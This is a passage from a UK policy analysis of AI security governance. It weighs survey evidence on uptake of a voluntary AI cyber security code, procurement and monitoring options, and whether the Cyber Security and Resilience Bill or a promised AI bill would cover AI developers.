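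These are high figures for a voluntary code less than a year old. The 50% is the most reliable, because respondents gave that answer before interviewers mentioned the code. But the survey covered companies that sell security, which have a commercial reason to follow government advice on it. An AI developer that has never heard of the code would not appear in the survey. DSIT accepts that uptake could be broader, and suggests directing awareness campaigns, incentives or enforcement at technology producers and their customers.

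About half of the security companies (51%) said legislation would encourage them to offer more AI security services, and about 70% said the same of higher client demand. The question was about expanding their business, so the 51% doesn't measure support for a law. These companies would also profit if a law required their customers to buy more security.

Government purchasing could increase demand for compliance with the code without legislation. Some respondents to the call for views suggested promoting the code through procurement, and DSIT replied that it was working with procurement officials. In the later survey, a security company was still suggesting that buyers make the code a condition of contracts, as some do with Cyber Essentials. Such a condition would give developers a reason to follow the code, and their bids would show how many claim to follow it.

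DSIT could also copy Copper Horse's method. Each year, a researcher could check how many of a few hundred listed AI developers publish a reporting policy, and how many of the developers that share model files publish hashes. The device series started in the year of the voluntary code, which gave later figures a baseline. Archived web pages could still provide a rough one for AI. The results would cover only the requirements that can be checked from public information, but they would be much more useful for a decision on regulation than the views of security companies.

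### Where UK law stands in October 2026

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the main UK cyber security legislation now before Parliament. It would update 2018 regulations that protect essential and digital services. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* gives electricity, water and the National Health Service as examples of services the bill would help to protect. According to ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website, the bill was due to begin its committee stage in the House of Lords on 1 September and was expected to become law in late 2026. Most of its effect was expected from around 2028, after ministers had consulted on detailed regulations.

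The bill is not aimed at AI developers. Its long title, published by UK Parliament, limits it to systems that people use or rely on for "essential activities". *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)*, by the law firm Kennedys, lists the kinds of organisation the bill would add: data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, suppliers designated as critical, and businesses that control large electrical loads. AI developers are not on that list. The bill might still cover a developer that runs a large data centre, or one that an essential service depends on heavily enough for a regulator to designate it. It could also affect other developers through contracts, for example if a hospital has to require stronger security from the company that supplies its diagnostic software.

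The government has also promised a separate law on AI. In January 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, repeated a commitment to place binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". He said the law would build on the voluntary promises companies had made at international AI safety summits, and DSIT said the law would give the government's AI Safety Institute a legal basis. Neither said whether companies would have to protect their weights or training data against attackers.

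The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, mainly because of risks to human rights. The narrower law Kyle described would leave most developers, including the fraud-detection company and the firm with the contract model, under the voluntary code.
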